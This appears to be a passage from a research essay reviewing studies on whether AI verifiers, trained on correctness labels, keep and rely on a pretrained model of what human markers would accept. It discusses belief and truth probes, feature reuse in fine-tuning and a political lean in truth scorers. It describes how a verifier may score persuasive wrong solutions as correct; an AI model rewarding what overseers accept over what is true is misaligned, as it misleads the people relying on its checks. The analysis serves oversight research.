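Pushes in random directions did almost nothing, so the direction matters. Mistral improved substantially. DeepSeek gained on one kind of story and lost on the other, and the share of stories where it got both versions right hardly changed, so the push may only have made it favour whichever answer differs from reality. Pushing Mistral along the direction for the character's belief alone also had little effect, although probes could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal for the observer's view masked the signal for the character's.

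Both models had been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from these results how much came from pretraining. This matters because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that belief representations become more reliable with instruction tuning and with model size. It adds that representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in prompt wording.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides better evidence on pretraining because its experiments mostly used base models. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with blue and "In fact the cup is" with red, though the base models needed a few worked examples first. Steele and colleagues then searched for small sets of directions that would change the answer when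 their contents were copied from one prompt into another.

They found two mechanisms. The first holds the colour and works the same way for belief and reality. Directions fitted on questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect across three model families. The second acts at the end of the question to select whose colour the model reports, and it has separate parts for belief and reality. In the base model OLMo-2-7B, erasing the belief part cut correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, and erasing the reality part cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Erasing either part had almost no effect on answers to the other kind of question.

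Steele and colleagues also illustrate why probes aren't enough. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Yet the directions that carried the colour to the answer did not distinguish the two.

A base model can have separate machinery for reporting what is true and what someone thinks, so correctness training could strengthen the first without using the second. But the prompt about the cup states the truth outright, whereas a verifier has to work out whether a solution is correct. The prompt also includes Anna as a character, while a solution to a word problem usually comes with no reader whose beliefs the network has been asked to track. These experiments don't show whether the network models such a reader anyway.

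Model size also matters for inferring what people think. In a related task, where the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, the three models with 3 billion parameters failed or guessed from word order, while three with 7 billion succeeded. The GPT-3 verifier of 2021 had 6 billion parameters, which falls between these sizes, so it may have started with a fairly weak model of human judgment.

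### Whether "believed" and "true" are different directions

A verifier needs to judge claims that nobody has marked as true or false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to this situation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. For each persona they collected false statements that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that those people would have rejected.

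A probe separated the two groups with 95.2% accuracy. The researchers compared its direction with that of a truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003. For two random directions, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.023. The truth probe did not score false claims higher when people at the time believed them. Those claims averaged −1.10, compared with −0.97 for false claims that people rejected and +0.41 for true claims that they accepted.

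The scores are more informative than the cosine, because every statement used to train the belief probe was false. A truth signal could not have helped the probe, so a nearly perpendicular direction is roughly what one would expect. But the 95.2% may be inflated. Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model write the statements and told it to include superseded theories in one group and fabricated historical events in the other, so the probe could have learned to recognize these kinds of claim.

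The larger difficulty is that people today also reject the aether, so a probe that tracked what educated people now accept, rather than truth, would have produced much the same scores. The experiment separates truth from past beliefs, but a verifier would share mistakes with its present-day human checkers. Testing for such shared mistakes would require false claims that are widely believed now, or wrong solutions that current readers accept.

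Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee unrelated readings. Let $t$ be the truth direction, $e$ the direction for what people believe, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The covariance of the two readings is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(t\cdot x,\;e\cdot x)=t^{\top}\Sigma\,e$$

The two readings can be strongly correlated even when $t\cdot e=0$. Suppose $t$ reads one activation and $e$ reads another, and the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. The directions are then perpendicular, but each reading predicts the other. Truth and belief are probably correlated across solutions too, since people accept most correct ones and reject many wrong ones. So even if the directions are separate, correctness labels would favour truth over belief only where the two disagree, as with the human simulator.

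A probe's reading of whether a statement is true can also change with context. Schouten and colleagues tested probes on Llama 2 models and on OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. They gave the models a school science question, a premise, and a proposed answer, then measured how the premise changed the probe's output for the answer. For one Llama2-7b probe trained on answers without premises, the average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the premise supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when it contradicted it.

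A good premise should change this probe's reading, but an unrelated premise or a string of random characters changed it about as much. Training the probes with premises present roughly halved the problem. When the researchers shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction in Llama2-13b, the reading for a later statement moved by up to about ten percentage points. So what the network represents as true early in a text can influence what it represents as true later.

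A confidently stated wrong step might make later steps look better to a verifier. Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. This deference could make a verifier behave like a trusting human reader even if it has no model of one.

Schouten and colleagues also acknowledged that truth directions may partly track commonly held belief, a concern earlier critics had raised. They did not test this, and sensitivity to context isn't evidence for it. Their results are therefore compatible with those on historical beliefs. The truth direction can be unaffected by what Victorians thought, shift with irrelevant text, and still follow present-day opinion to some unknown degree.

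A statement's truth score seems mostly, but not completely, independent of the viewpoint the network is writing in. Training Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona made it speak as the persona about 98% of the time. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of false beliefs from the persona's period by only 0.05. Still, for all 15 personas, a prompt asking for the persona lowered the scores of those beliefs less than the scores of other falsehoods.

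### How well base models predict people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well language models predict real people's decisions, which is a different task from reading a fictional belief out of a network. It used 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each model received the rules and the history so far, and the study compared the probability the model put on "accept", or the equivalent, with what the person did.

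Base models had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons. That count excludes comparisons where neither model's correlation reached 0.3 or where a model put too little probability on the permitted answers. With those included, base models still led 380 to 100. They must have learned what they know about how people behave in these games largely from text prediction.

Of the four types of game, the persuasion game is the closest to judging a solution. A seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and a human buyer decides whether to trust the description and pay. Base models won 32 of the 36 comparisons in this game, but no model reached a correlation of 0.4. Across all four types, only four pairs contained a model that reached 0.5. Because each decision is a yes or a no, even predictions based on the exact odds would have a correlation below 1, but these correlations are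 still modest.

The base models' advantage also depended on the history of play. Tuned models predicted better in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and they beat base models 57 to 14 on one-shot matrix games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning shifts a model toward behaviour that people endorse, which helps it predict people when they do behave that way. Marking a single solution looks more like a one-off decision than a late round of a repeated game, so a base model may have no advantage in predicting markers.

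Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, studied how people answer questions about beliefs, including their mistakes. They used answers from 613 people who had each completed the last sentence of a story about a moved object. They gave the same stories to 41 base and tuned models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible locations.

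People answered correctly about 83% of the time. The best models, including the base version of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, and the average across models was 56.4%. A tuned version of OLMo 2 13B predicted human answers best, accounting for 26% of the variation between stories. Larger models predicted people better, but instruction tuning had no significant effect after controlling for model size and the amount of training text. None of the models fully accounted for how strongly people responded to what the character knew.

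Models did reproduce one human bias, which was to attribute a mistaken belief to John more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of the human effect fell within the range of the models' effect sizes. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle produce this bias. If so, a network could learn some patterns in human error without representing the people who make the errors.

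### Predicting an average marker or modelling a particular one

A "human model" in a verifier might only predict how the average marker judges. A network could do this by learning that people tend to accept long, tidy, confident solutions, without representing what anyone knows or notices. Modelling an evaluator's psychology means tracking what a particular person has read, knows and would miss, so that the prediction changes when any of those change.

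Trott and colleagues pooled participants' answers for each story, so the 26% figure applies to the average answer. The game data come from individuals, but a model could predict a buyer's next decision from the pattern of earlier ones without inferring what the buyer believed.

Steele and colleagues have the clearest evidence of something more psychological. When they changed which of two painters an observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases. When the text had already stated the belief, adding a similar clause did not change the answer. The model therefore inferred the belief from what the observer could see, although the belief was only about an object's colour in a story of a few sentences.

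Predicting that someone will accept a wrong solution is harder. This is a false-belief problem, because the network has to detect the error and also represent that the person won't. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested did best when the character had the same information as the reader of the story. Base models are therefore weakest on the kind of case where a model of human mistakes would matter most.

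Either kind of model could produce shared errors, and a rough model of what the average marker likes might be enough to produce them. A human simulator would need the psychological kind to stay accurate on unfamiliar solutions.

It is well established that, in simple cases, some base models represent what a described person believes, use that information when a question calls for it, and can report reality separately. The claim that they also store an estimate of whether an undescribed reader would accept a particular solution is an inference. It is reasonable because the training text contains so much marking and arguing, but the game and story results suggest that the estimate would be rough. It is even less certain whether this estimate is separate from the network's representation of correctness, because the best evidence for separation compares truth with beliefs that people have already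 abandoned.

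## What training on correctness does to features the network already has

A verifier that starts from a base model probably starts with a rough estimate of whether people would accept a solution. Training on correctness labels may leave this estimate in use, or it may disconnect, suppress, or erase it. If training *disconnects* the estimate, the network still computes it, but the score no longer depends on it. If training *suppresses* the estimate, later computation cancels or corrects its effect. In both cases, the network still stores a model of human judgment. If training *erases* the estimate, even a fresh probe can't recover the information.

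Researchers have studied in some detail how fine-tuning affects what a network has already learned about grammar, counting and story plots. None of the experiments below examined a model of human judgment, so they offer evidence only by analogy.

### Why training reuses what is there

The last layer of a plain scalar verifier holds a list of activations $h$ for each solution, and the raw score is a weighted sum of them, $z=u\cdot h$. Suppose, for simplicity, that training changes only the weights $u$. Under cross-entropy, one step on a solution with label $c$ and score $s$ changes the raw score of any other solution, with activations $h'$, by

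$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(c-s)\;h\cdot h'$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The label contributes only the single number $c-s$. Which other solutions gain or lose depends on the overlap $h\cdot h'$, and pretraining has already fixed that. If two solutions share the feature "readers would accept this", labelling one of them correct raises the score of the other. Over many examples these changes cancel out unless the feature goes along with correctness. If it does, its weight starts growing from the first step.

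A feature the network did not learn in pretraining takes longer to learn, because several layers have to change together before it helps, and each change alone barely lowers the loss. Training on correctness labels also does little to remove an unused feature, because the gradient reaches a feature only through the weights that connect it to the score. We should therefore expect this training to quickly determine which features the verifier uses, but to have much less effect on which ones it stores.

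### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that which of the available features training picks up depends on two measurable quantities. The paper aimed to explain why fine-tuned models so often rely on crude shortcuts when probes find much better information inside them. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, encodes who did what to whom well enough for probes to recover it with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, a BERT model classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words match. In its training data, that shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the pairs with matching words.

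The first quantity is *extractability*, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the pretrained representation. Lovering and colleagues measured it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. The faster a classifier becomes accurate, the shorter the description. For a target feature $t$ that always predicts the label and a shortcut $s$ that usually does, the relative extractability of the target is $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$. The second quantity is *evidence*, the share of training examples where the shortcut is present without the target, so that relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

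They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the shortcut after seeing counterexamples in only 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

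Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned several pretrained models on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Where the target was easier to extract, models did not use the shortcut even when both features fitted every training example. These correlations do not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

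For a verifier, the target is correctness, and a possible shortcut is whether readers would accept the solution. The evidence against using this shortcut is the share of training solutions that are wrong but acceptable to readers. The account predicts that the verifier will use its model of human judgment if such solutions are rare and acceptance is easier to extract than correctness. Both conditions seem quite likely on difficult mathematics.

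But a verifier could also use much simpler shortcuts than acceptance, such as a solution's length or tidy layout. Both should be easier to extract than a detailed simulation of a reader. If people are also swayed by length and layout, a verifier that relies on them could share people's mistakes without having any model of people. The grammar tasks also differ from marking in that BERT and the other large models could learn each target perfectly by itself, whereas a verifier may be unable to work out whether a hard solution is correct.

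The amount of pretraining probably affects which features a model relies on after fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with a lot of data. If this carries over to verifiers, those built from today's heavily pretrained models should rely less on surface patterns. They might instead rely more on correctness, or on a better model of the reader.

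Some verifiers learn to write out their verdicts through reinforcement learning, so it matters whether the same account holds for that kind of training. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-2 on film reviews in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. In one task, the reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10 (the target feature) and negative text otherwise. The model could instead follow a shortcut, the word "review" placed before the rating. With no counterexamples in training, models did better on prompts that separated the target from the shortcut when the target was relatively easy to extract. Three tasks with progressively harder targets needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model stopped following the shortcut.

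Models that learned not to follow the shortcut didn't always learn the target. In most tasks, more counterexamples did not reliably improve results on prompts that had the target without the shortcut. In the hardest task, when counterexamples made up half the data, the model apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on the simplest prompts, so the correlations describe only runs where training broadly worked. A verifier could similarly stop accepting solutions for being persuasive and start rejecting more solutions in general, without getting any better at finding mistakes.

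### A theory of reuse

Extractability is a regularity measured in experiments. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar one from the mathematics of gradient descent, for a network simple enough to solve. This *diagonal linear network* computes $f(x)=\beta\cdot x$, so each input dimension $d$ acts as a feature with strength $\beta_d$. Each strength is the difference between two products of a first-layer weight and an output weight, so it can be positive or negative. The network first learns a pretraining task. The output weights are then reset to a fixed size $\gamma$, and the network learns a second task with less data.

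With so little data, many choices of $\beta$ fit the second task perfectly. The theorem states which one training selects:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta \sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)\quad\text{subject to a perfect fit,}$$

$$\sqrt{k_d}=2c(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta^{\mathrm{pre}}_d/c)^2}\Big)+\gamma^2$$

Here $\beta^{\mathrm{pre}}_d$ is the feature's strength after pretraining, and $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. $\lambda$, which lies between −1 and 1, compares the scale of the first layer with that of the output layer. The function $q$ behaves like a penalty for using a feature. It grows roughly with the square of $\beta_d$ when $\beta_d$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k_d}$, and roughly in proportion to $\beta_d$ when $\beta_d$ is large. This penalty comes from the weights' starting values, not from a term added to the loss.

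Features that were strong in pretraining have a large $k_d$ and carry a smaller penalty. In one limiting case the total penalty becomes $\sum_d \beta_d^2/|\beta^{\mathrm{pre}}_d|$. For the same $\beta_d$, the penalty on a feature that had strength 1 in pretraining is then a hundredth of the penalty on one that had strength 0.01.

Training can follow four regimes, depending on the network's starting weights. In a "lazy" regime, training keeps the features roughly fixed and changes how the network combines them, while in a "rich" regime it reshapes the features and favours solutions that use only a few.

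| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Where it gave the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, whether or not pretraining used them | Tasks that need new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Many of the pretrained features | Tasks that need all the same features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, old or new | None of the three kinds of task compared |
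| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A small selection of pretrained features | Tasks that need a subset of the old features |

The main result is that no starting weights maximize both the preference for old features and the preference for few features. The best compromise depends on the task. The relative scale of the layers is an important way to control this trade-off, and a smaller scale in the earlier layers helps the network select and refine a few of its old features.

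Anguita and colleagues found the same pattern in an image network, which they pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned to tell two others apart. Shrinking the earlier layers relative to the last improved its accuracy. After fine-tuning, its representation had fewer effective dimensions, and these were largely ones it already had. Lippl and Lindsey presented an earlier version of the theory in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023). They reported signs that vision transformers select a small set of old features without any rescaling. Language models are also transformers, so verifiers may do the same.

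Marking arithmetic plausibly needs only a small part of what text prediction needs, and this selective regime does best on tasks of that kind. If the network has one feature for whether a step is valid and another for whether people would accept it, and the two nearly always agree, a preference for few features would tend to keep only the stronger one, which could easily be acceptance. Text prediction rewards a network for anticipating what people write, including their mistakes, but for knowing whether a difficult step is valid only when that affects the text. However, the theory is about diagonal linear networks, which can't check a step or simulate a reader, so it supports only the general expectation that strong old features are easy to reuse.

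### What happens to features that training stops using

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities. They pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly *a* and only rarely *b*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model apparently learned to count *a* and add one. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* but made it worse at the new task. They called this kind of small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

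A verifier could learn a wrapper of this kind too. It might estimate whether a reader would accept a solution and then correct the estimate for the mistakes readers usually make. Its scores could be more accurate than any reader's and still depend on a model of human judgment.

The same team pretrained language models on simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the models' activations. In the clearest comparison, fine-tuning had cut the share of stories with twists to 12%, which was also the starting rate of a control model that never saw twists in pretraining. After 300 steps of retraining on twists, the fine-tuned models produced them in 69% or 81% of stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 44% for the control. Some other fine-tuning methods had barely suppressed twists, so quick recovery in those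 models is weaker evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also found that probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability, mainly at the higher of their two learning rates.

Newer work suggests that these hidden features eventually disappear. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the strings they generated. But they could still interpret those rules in prompts, and their internal representations of the rules stayed almost unchanged, starting to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

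The two changes have different causes. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. When the steps are random noise, many of them cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to travel a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{suppress}}\propto \frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{erase}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

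Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships over a tenfold range of learning rates, with the lowest rate delaying suppression by a factor of ten and erasure by a factor of a hundred relative to the highest. When they changed the loss so that it no longer pushed down options the model had already ruled out, the representations still decayed on the same schedule. So the decay came from random drift, not from continued pressure against the unused rules.

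These experiments also test the idea that training searches only near its starting weights. An explicit penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed the decay of the representations and could prevent it. The weight decay that developers commonly use pulls weights toward zero instead, and when it was strong enough, the representations disappeared sooner. An unused model of human judgment should therefore last longer in a verifier trained briefly, at a low learning rate and with little weight decay.

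In a small transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output fell sharply well before 100 steps, and the representations of French began to deteriorate only after that point. Before they deteriorated, the model recovered its French immediately when it was given French again, but afterwards relearning was much harder. There is little evidence for larger models. Two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed a similar separation only in limited cases.

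In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT on tasks with very different amounts of data and found that large fine-tuning sets can remove much of the grammatical information that probes detect. One probe tested whether the model's last layer revealed that two neighbouring words had been swapped. Its accuracy was 83% before fine-tuning. After five passes over 364,000 pairs of questions, it fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but after five passes over only 7,000 of those pairs, it was still 78%.

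The number of training steps explained most of this difference. When BERT trained on a small set for as many steps as it had on the full set, it lost about as much. The 2021 verifiers trained on 750,000 labelled solutions, about twice the number of question pairs, so developers can't assume that a verifier's training is too short to erase anything. But those verifiers were GPT-3 models, much larger than BERT, and the amount lost may well depend on model size and learning rate.

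Layers near the output changed most. In the same fine-tuned BERT, the probe's score fell by 29 percentage points at layer 12, by 13 at layer 7 and not at all at layer 2. Researchers have found information about characters' beliefs mainly in the middle layers of language models, where it would be partly protected. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that training on a second, much smaller task did not restore the lost information. But that task, like the first, was about recognizing paraphrases, so it is a weaker test of recovery than retraining the lost ability, as was done with the plot twists.

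Results from modern language models are compatible with gradual damage but provide less evidence about where it occurs. According to *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples answered factual questions up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. We can't tell from wrong answers alone whether fine-tuning erased the knowledge or suppressed it. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that smaller learning rates reduce such losses but that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. More pretraining could therefore give a verifier a better model of human judgment that is also easier to damage.

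This drift affects only features that training no longer maintains. If a model of human judgment helps predict correctness, training on the labels will counteract the drift. The 2021 verifiers also kept training on contractors' solutions, which should preserve features useful for imitating human mathematical writing, whether or not the score depends on them.

### When correctness labels favour a human model

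A small calculation shows when a verifier gains from using predicted human acceptance. Suppose half of all solutions are correct. The network has a direct check that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and a prediction of whether people would accept the solution, which matches correctness 90% of the time. For one solution, the check says "wrong" but the network predicts that people would accept it. If the two signals make unrelated mistakes, the odds that the solution is correct are

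$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\frac{9}{4}$$

or a probability of 69%. The verifier with the lowest loss on correctness labels would therefore overrule its own check and side with the imagined readers.

Suppose the training set contains so many persuasive wrong solutions that acceptance no longer carries information about correctness, as might happen if the verifier trains against a prover that writes them. The last factor becomes 1, the odds fall to 1/4, and the probability is 20%. Suppose instead that acceptance stays as informative as before but the direct check is 99% accurate. The odds are then $(0.01/0.99)\times 9 = 1/11$, and the probability is about 8%. In both cases the verifier's verdict matches the result of its direct check.

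These two remedies affect the score differently. Under the same assumptions, the ideal raw score is a sum with one term for each signal. The term for acceptance is plus or minus $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, however good the check is. Making acceptance uninformative reduces this term to zero, so the score no longer depends on the human model. Improving the check leaves the acceptance term unchanged but makes the check's term the larger of the two. When the 99% check returns "wrong", predicted acceptance still moves the score from about 0.1% to 8%, so the verifier still uses its human model, but that model no longer decides the verdict. It also helps less, since adding acceptance lowers the average loss by about 0.25 with the 80% check but by only about 0.017 with the 99% check.

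The calculation assumes that each signal is equally reliable on correct and incorrect solutions, that the verifier combines them ideally, and that new solutions resemble the training set. The 90% figure has to account for both people's mistakes and the network's mistakes in predicting people, so it may be too high, given that base models predict human decisions only roughly.

The assumption that the two signals make unrelated mistakes is probably false, because both tend to be wrong on hard solutions. This overlap makes the more reliable signal even more likely to be right when the two disagree. If the 80% check and predicted acceptance are both wrong on 5% of solutions, instead of the 2% expected by chance, the probability that predicted acceptance is right when they disagree rises from 69% to 75%. With the 99% check, if both are wrong on 0.5% of solutions, that probability falls from 8%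 to about 5%.

Correctness labels therefore discourage the use of a human model only if human judgment is wrong on some training solutions and the network can also detect something that predicts correctness better. Without that better signal, relying on whether people would accept a solution may still give the lowest average loss, because the network can't distinguish persuasive wrong solutions from the many that deserve acceptance. In the example, wrong solutions that people would accept make up 5% of the training set. On Lovering and colleagues' account, a real network may rely on acceptance even more than the ideal one does if the direct check is harder to extract.

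### How the score is read out

The design of the output affects which features the labels can reach. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a score from the same language model. An *explicit* reward model applies a new set of weights to the final activations, as a scalar verifier does. An *implicit* one has no separate output. Its score comes from how much more probable the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has become since training began:

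$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. Both kinds learn from pairs of a better and a worse response.

For an explicit model with fixed activations, a training step changes a new response's score according to how the response's activations overlap with those of the training pair, much as in the formula for $\Delta z'$. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the new response contains the same tokens as the training pair. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

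To test this, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The difference was smaller with realistic chat data, where explicit models also lost accuracy on paraphrases and translations. On unfamiliar subjects, implicit models did as well or better.

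Most of these models learned from preferences, but those in one experiment learned from correctness. They had to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new examples, explicit models reached 98.0% accuracy and implicit models 99.3%, even though the implicit models could not produce any valid routes. So the implicit models' weakness with reworded replies doesn't come from needing to solve a task to check it.

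The main conclusions about explicit models also held for verifiers whose score is the probability of "Yes", so both common verifier designs generalize through the meaning encoded in their activations. This helps them recognize a familiar mistake in new words, but it would also carry a model of human judgment over to new solutions. If the correct solutions in training tend to be ones readers would accept, and the activations represent acceptance, then training will also raise the scores of other acceptable solutions, however they are worded. An implicit verifier might transfer less of this model, but only by depending more on particular wordings, which it also learned from people.

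It also matters whether the output weights are new, as in a scalar verifier, or come from the language model, as in a "Yes" verifier. Lovering and colleagues found that T5 needed more counterexamples than the other large models. They suspected this was because they had replaced its pretrained text output with a new output layer. In the theory by Anguita and colleagues, larger initial output weights make fine-tuning depend less on pretraining, so the scale of a new output layer might affect how much of a human model a verifier reuses.

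At one extreme, developers can freeze everything except the output weights, and Razin and colleagues note that reward models built this way have performed competitively. Such a verifier keeps whatever model of human judgment the language model had, because training on correctness labels changes only how much the score depends on it. Running the same probe for human acceptance on this verifier and a fully trained one would measure how much of that model full training erases.

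## Whether verdicts still carry traces of the starting model

If a verifier still depends on what its language model learned in pretraining, this should be detectable from its scores alone. Verifiers trained on the same labels from different starting models should disagree in consistent ways, especially on questions the labels don't cover. The closest experiments only partly test this. One used truth labels but only one family of starting models, and another compared several starting models but used labels from human preferences.

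### Truth labels and political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained networks that are close to verifiers. Each network reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, and the training labels record whether the answer is true. The networks started as Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They had no preference tuning before training on the truth labels, which makes this a cleaner test than most.

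The labels came from four datasets. FEVER covers facts about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers school science. TruthfulQA contains questions meant to draw false answers from language models. The fourth contains about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, such as the true statement that the British Museum is in London and the false one that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

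Each training example paired a true answer $y^+$ with a false one $y^-$. The usual loss for such pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\ln\sigma\big(z_\theta(x,y^+)-z_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $z$ is again the raw score. The loss falls as the true answer's score rises above the false one's.

Fulay and colleagues then gave the trained scorers 13,855 topic-matched pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says the law should require paid family leave and the right-leaning one says employers should decide. For each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, they averaged the scores over five training runs. Left-leaning statements had the higher average in 11 of the 12, and the gap usually grew with model size.

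To check whether the truth datasets contained politics, Fulay and colleagues searched them for political keywords suggested by GPT-4 and read the examples that matched. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. They removed the political examples before training, so the result of 11 in 12 comes from the cleaned data.

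Another possibility is that true statements and left-leaning statements share a style. For instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a scorer could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using counts of single words and runs of two or three words. On the machine-written facts, this classifier showed a political pattern like the neural scorers', so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's pattern had no clear relationship to the neural scorers'.

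The lean also varied by topic. A regression on all 12 combinations gives a general coefficient for political side and an adjustment for each topic. Based on the sum of the two, left-leaning statements were about 0.23 points ahead on labor unions and 0.07 on climate change, while right-leaning statements were about 0.15 ahead on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation.

A single learned rule that left-leaning claims are true would not produce this mixture. Scientific consensus doesn't explain it well either, because the gap was larger on unions, where the dispute is mostly about values, than on climate.

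### How much of the lean comes from pretraining

Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. The loss rewards only a higher score for the true answer, so the political gap probably comes from some property that correlates with truth in the training pairs and with left-leaning views in the test pairs. That property could be truth itself, tone, familiarity or what informed people accept. Pretraining affects which of these the network can detect easily, but the experiment doesn't show which one the network used.

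The study did not include a network that started from random weights. Such a comparison would have limited value, because a network trained only on a few thousand short statements would know very little about truth or politics, and if it showed no lean, that might only mean it had learned almost nothing. A comparison with base models pretrained on different text would be more informative. All 12 combinations used Pythia models and the same test statements, so they count as far fewer than 12 independent confirmations.

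The test statements also have problems. A small language model used to check them rated left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. The researchers noticed that some of the odd cases expressed one side's view in the other side's style. This suggests that GPT-3.5 did not write the two sides equally well, and a scorer might react to that difference.

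The word-counting control can't rule out negative tone as a cause of the scorers' left lean. In the FEVER samples that Fulay and colleagues print, false statements often claim that someone has only ever done one thing or is incapable of another. Several of the right-leaning samples also restrict or forbid something. A pretrained network may recognize a restriction in any wording, while a word counter can't. But negative tone can't be the whole explanation, because many of the true answers in the TruthfulQA samples are themselves denials, and at least two of the three scorers trained on that set still favoured left-leaning statements.

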